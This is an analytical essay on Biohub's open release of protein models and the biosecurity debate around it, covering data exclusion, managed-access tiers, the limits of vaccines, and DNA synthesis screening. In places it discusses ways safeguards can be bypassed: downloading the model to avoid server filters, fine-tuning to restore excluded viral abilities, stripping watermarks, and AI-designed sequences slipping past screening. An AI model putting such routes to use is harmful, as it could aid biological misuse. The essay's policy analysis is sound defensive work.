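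Chan argued that a "neutral nonprofit" can bring together universities and companies that might not join a competitor's project. She added that an organisation that has to concentrate on a few large projects will probably not choose a rare disease such as spinal muscular atrophy, but a scientist who cares about that disease can work on it if the tools are free. Rives described the release as "an open discovery engine, so anyone can build on it". He said that within a week people had connected it to AI agents that automate protein design. Biohub had hoped for this kind of inventiveness, but such agents may also reduce the expertise a user needs.

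These reasons have little in common with Meta's commercial ones, because Biohub isn't trying to win a platform or protect a product. Candido told Benchling that there was "no reason for us to keep it proprietary" and joked that the decision hadn't taken much thought. Biohub's motives are easier to trust than Meta's because its reasons are faster science and pooled data. But Biohub also has less incentive to be cautious, since Meta can earn money from a model while withholding the weights, whereas Biohub would lose some of its impact and earn nothing.

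Scientists want to change the models, which is a better argument for open weights than faster science. Faster science does not always require downloads, since Biohub lets scientists use the models on its servers for free. Candido said the most powerful uses of ESMC come from building another model on top of it, and ESMFold2 is an example. Biohub directs users who want to fine-tune ESMC to the downloadable version.

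The No Priors interviewers also asked whether the same reasoning should apply to Meta's language models. Zuckerberg called it "sort of a similar philosophy overall". He said he wants to put tools in individuals' hands at both organizations, and that open source is one way to do this but not the only one. He added that Biohub would have to balance biosafety considerations, but did not explain how.

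### The safety review and the use policy

Biohub gives part of the explanation under "Frontier Safety" in its code repository and on its model cards. A safety team assesses the benefits and risks of each model or tool before release and develops protections where it thinks they are necessary. Biohub says the team considers accidents and deliberate misuse, and also looks at existing comparable open-source models, which is in effect a marginal-risk test. For the May release, Biohub assessed the language models, ESMFold2, the feature tools, the Atlas and the binder design system separately.

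Biohub also tested how much the models would help with "specific misuse-relevant functional tasks". The model cards don't include the results and refer readers to an appendix of the scientific preprint for details. Meta, by comparison, put Muse Glimmer's scores on the model card itself. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity specialist and physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, co-wrote the preprint. She has testified to Congress on AI and biology (Pannu, 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). Her authorship doesn't show how much she influenced the decision to release the models.

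The filters on Biohub's servers can also block legitimate work on controlled pathogens and toxins, such as developing a vaccine, so scientists can apply for an exemption. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says a review may take up to 30 days. Researchers who don't want to wait can download the model instead, as can people whose applications Biohub would refuse.

Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated the same day as the release, prohibits work related to biological or chemical weapons. It also bars users from identifying or reconstructing "sequences of concern", evading filters or monitoring, and using the tools for military purposes. Biohub reserves the right to monitor users and can suspend or end the access of those who break the rules. Losing access matters only to people who depend on Biohub's servers. Biohub asks people to follow the policy whenever they use the model,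 but the MIT licence places no limits on what the model can be used for.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Data exclusion is one of the few protections that can stay with a downloaded model. The developer removes hazardous sequences before training so the model never learns their patterns. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, proposed this, among other measures, in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), reasoning that a design tool trained without virus or toxin data might be unable to generate dangerous designs.

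EvolutionaryScale did this with ESM3-open, the small downloadable version of ESM3, by removing viral sequences and the sequences of toxins on official control lists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes this version as the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on whole genomes instead of proteins, likewise left out viruses that infect humans.

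The exclusion mainly hinders research into viruses. It made Evo 2 worse at predicting the genetic sequences of human viruses and how the virus behind Covid-19 would change to evade immunity. Vaccine developers would like help with this kind of prediction, so the exclusion removed a beneficial use along with the harmful one. Later research found that further training can partly restore the excluded abilities, so the protection isn't permanent.

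Excluding viral sequences from a protein model's training data may change less than expected. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) examined how ESM models represent viral proteins. ESM3-open was trained without viral sequences, yet its representations still separated viral proteins from those of cells. Other ESM models, trained on a small proportion of viral sequences, did the same. The paper cites tests suggesting that models of this kind are less reliable on viral proteins in general. If so, researchers lose less from the exclusion than they would with a model that handled viral proteins well, but the exclusion also gives less protection. The separation could also help screening systems recognise viral sequences.

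On ESMC's model card, Biohub lists the three databases and warns that they represent some groups of organisms better than others, but does not mention excluding viruses or toxins. If Biohub did not exclude them, the only built-in protection in a downloaded copy of ESMC is whatever the model happens to be bad at, and the decision to publish it depends heavily on the safety team's judgement that the model adds little to what people could already do.

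## Whether the argument for openness holds in biology

Zuckerberg is less sure of his argument when it comes to biology. In the August 2026 essay, published by Meta, he writes that the abilities scientists use to design drugs could also help others design harmful compounds. He wants to approach this risk with "additional humility" because history offers few precedents for judging how likely it is. He notes that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

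Meanwhile, he wants AI companies to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks of their models. He asks governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than limiting the spread of knowledge. He also wants governments to speed up cures, partly by streamlining how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests and approves treatments.

The rarity of past attacks is real evidence, but it comes from a time when an attack took unusual skill. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are spreading abilities that only state programmes used to have. The lack of a profit motive helps explain why there have been few attackers, but it is not very reassuring either, since Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released nerve gas in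 the Tokyo subway in 1995, was not seeking money.

### The case for restricting some models and data

Zuckerberg's plan to make adjustments suits hosted models, but once a developer releases a model openly, it can change only its later releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights have "no undo button" and that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

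How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A toxin can injure many people, but it doesn't spread from one to the next. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), therefore want developers to test their models first for abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Zuckerberg writes mostly about harmful compounds, and for those it may be reasonable to wait for examples and then respond. But if the first example is a pandemic, the response will come too late for many people.

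Restricting access may also do less harm in biology. The workshop paper *Position: Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity* argues that millions of people have a use for a general language model, while only a small research community legitimately needs the most hazardous biological tools. It recommends giving those tools to trusted researchers and institutions and keeping lower-risk work open.

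The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published a detailed version of this idea in January 2026. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts models into four risk levels and sets stricter conditions for downloading a model than for using it on a server, where the host can monitor requests.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it on a server |
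|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Users who also have a reason to need it | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
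| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Users with a specific project that requires it | Users who also have a reason to need it |

At level 2, a developer might only confirm a user's email address and institution. At level 4, it would also look at project plans and funding documents. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Hosting can offset some of that disadvantage, because a scientist without powerful computers or much programming skill may find a hosted model easier to use than a downloaded one.

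Biohub's May release seems more open than this framework recommends. ESMC closely resembles the example for level 2, and the framework assigns a higher level to models whose novel designs have worked in the laboratory, as Biohub's binders did. A developer following the framework would have asked users for at least an email address and an affiliation before allowing downloads. But Carter and Butchello offer their examples as a guide for developers who can't do a full risk assessment, and Biohub did its own assessment.

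Withholding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can train an equivalent model on public data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controls on the data, with five Biosecurity Data Levels numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which anyone could use without restriction. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Levels 2 to 4 cover data that link viruses to dangerous properties, with level 4 reserved for data on variants with enhanced properties from virus families likely to cause human pandemics.

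Researchers would need to register for level 1, and for the higher levels they would need accredited identities and then approval for each use. For levels 3 and 4 they would send their code to the data in a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind both private and publicly funded laboratories, and scientists could appeal its decisions. The restrictions would be lifted for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing matters most then.

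Jassi Pannu, one of the lead authors, also co-wrote the preprint on Biohub's models and discloses funding and consulting fees from CZI. These ties are consistent with the argument by Bloomfield and colleagues that controls on pathogen data would make open models safer. Someone who wanted to fine-tune an open model for harm would find it harder to get the data.

The proposal applies only to new data, so existing public collections would stay public. It also assumes that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do because they cannot learn enough from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that some models already predict viral fitness without those measurements. If larger models get good at this, the levels will need revision.

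### The wrong baseline for a design tool

In 2024 Zuckerberg proposed judging a model by how much it adds to a Google search. Researchers can test this fairly directly for a language model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND Corporation study in which 45 people planned a hypothetical attack. Plans made with the internet and a language model scored about as well as plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and found no statistically significant advantage for those who used GPT-4. With samples this small, the studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

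These results are also old. Meta's testers have since been unable to rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, could contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack.

The search-engine test fits biological models much less well. If a model is valuable because it designs proteins unlike any in the databases, a search will not find those designs. Public training data doesn't help the argument for openness much either, because nobody could have worked out the designs by reading billions of sequences. A better baseline is what a trained biologist could do with the best design tools already available for download.

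Peppin and colleagues would object that an attacker with a design still has to make the biological agent, test it and release it, which takes equipment, materials and practical laboratory skills that people don't learn from a screen. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials. They found no known case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm, and concluded that biological harm from AI was a "future risk rather than an immediate threat".

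This is a good argument for openness. Legitimate laboratories already have the equipment and staff to use a better design tool immediately, while most would-be attackers would still be unable to carry out the next step. It is also a reason to doubt alarming claims based only on what a model can do on a computer.

But the argument is less reassuring about people who have the skills, since for them the design may be the hard part. The obstacles are also getting smaller. Pannu and colleagues describe language models that operate biological tools for inexperienced users, and laboratories that run experiments automatically. Peppin and colleagues also relied partly on the tools being unreliable, which is less true now that many of Biohub's binder designs work on the first attempt.

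Both sides have little evidence. When Pannu and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Although Peppin and colleagues are sceptical, they recommend that safety researchers concentrate on models built for biology rather than on every general-purpose model.

Marginal risk is still the right idea for biology, but it has to be assessed separately for each release. For ESMFold2 the assessment favours openness, because similar tools were already available. The case for openness would be much weaker for a model with a dangerous capability that no open model already had.

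### Patches and vaccines

Zuckerberg's general case depends on defenders staying ahead of attackers by having the same models and more computing power. This is at least possible in software, where a company that finds a flaw can write a patch and send it to most of its users within days. Copying the patch costs almost nothing, and it works the same way on every machine. Many neglected systems stay unpatched for much longer, but the delay is mostly organisational.

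Vaccines are slower at every stage. Developers have to test a vaccine on volunteers and wait to see whether it protects them. Factories have to make billions of doses, and someone has to give each dose to a person, who may refuse it.

Suppose one person catches a new disease and the total number of people infected doubles every five days. After 100 days, the total would have doubled 20 times, to about a million. If nothing slowed the disease, it would infect everyone in the world in about 165 days.

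Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 around 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, about 325 days later. It was the first Covid-19 vaccine authorised on the basis of a completed large trial, though Russia and China had allowed others earlier without such results. The interval was extraordinarily short by historical standards, but still about twice as long as the imaginary epidemic took to reach everyone.

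No real epidemic grows like this for long, because people stay at home, governments close schools, and more people become immune. The calculation leaves out these effects. If isolation and testing stretched the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become only 32 in 100 days. So in the first months, the defence depends mainly on slowing the spread, and protein models contribute little to that.

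Supporters of openness can reply that open models also speed up countermeasures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. Biological models could help researchers choose vaccine targets, design antibodies and predict which variants will escape existing immunity. They could be especially valuable before an outbreak, when there is time to develop vaccines against whole families of viruses.

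During an outbreak, the gain may be smaller. Moderna and its partners in the US government settled the genetic sequence of their Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of the genome's publication, thanks to years of earlier research on related viruses. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the remaining eleven months, so a perfect design tool would have saved only about two days. Zuckerberg's proposal to streamline the FDA addresses the longer delay, but governments can streamline regulation whether or not anyone publishes model weights.

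Vaccine developers are also mostly known organisations that could pass an identity check, so managed access need not keep the tools from them. It could keep out researchers at small or new institutions, who would have to wait for approval during an emergency. This drawback is a good reason for Bloomfield and colleagues' exemption for outbreaks.

### Screening DNA orders

If a vaccine comes too late, defenders have to stop an attacker earlier. A protein designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, which usually requires DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, though some make it on a benchtop machine. A supplier can screen an order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

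Biosecurity specialists largely agree with Zuckerberg that DNA synthesis is a good place for controls. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for a legal requirement to screen synthesis orders. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced the letter.

A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers mostly certified themselves before, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening services. Suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA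 and RNA), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would help do this.

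*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes three American specialists on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse of DNA harder and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. She considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

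Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses work on rules in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the field meets both targets, some orders will get through unchecked.

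Screening also has to keep up with the models. It works best on sequences that resemble known threats, but new design tools are valuable partly because their output resembles nothing known. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that updated screening software performed well on sequences reworked by AI, but urged developing new methods. One idea is to mark AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can recognise them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an early version from Google DeepMind called SynthID Bio. This would work better for hosted models because, as Carter and Butchello warn, users of an open model can remove built-in watermarks.

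Zuckerberg is probably right that DNA is easier to control than knowledge. But in his essay he relies on physical controls as one of the main defences against misuse of models that people can already download, and those controls are still voluntary for private buyers in the United States. A later president could also revise the November policy after a model's weights have been published, and nobody can recall them. Screening is a good reason to worry less about low-risk models, but it is not yet strong enough to justify releasing a high-risk one.

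### Which models to restrict

Biological models carry very different risks. VariantFormer's predictions of gene activity could help explain why people get ill, but they aren't of much use to someone trying to make a virus spread. The more relevant concern is privacy. Many institutions restrict access to human genome data, and Carter and Butchello note that some experts want similar limits on models trained on it. If VariantFormer reveals nothing about the people whose data it was trained on, there is little reason to restrict it.

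It is harder to decide whether to release a protein structure predictor openly. Scientists in many fields use these predictors, most of them for work unrelated to pathogens, and checking every user would be expensive for little benefit. Prediction alone looks like level 1 in NTI's framework. But Biohub used ESMFold2 to search for new binders, so a predictor can become part of a design tool. A developer therefore has to assess everything it releases together, including what users can do by combining the parts. Even if open release was reasonable for ESMFold2, a much better successor might need restrictions.

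The case for restriction is strongest for a model trained on human viruses and measurements of how their variants behave. Such a model could contribute to a harm that spreads by itself, and few people need it. It also has considerable benefits, since its predictions could help vaccine developers prepare for new variants. Pannu and colleagues want restrictions to work like "a scalpel rather than an ax", and recommend judging models by what they can do rather than by a list of named pathogens.

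Even if a general model is trained without virus data, someone can add the data later through fine-tuning. Controls on the most dangerous new data would make that harder. Scientists who need a virus model could use it on a server after a check of their identity and project. Biohub could provide this access with its existing servers and exemption reviews, but in an outbreak it would have to answer requests much faster than its current limit of 30 days.
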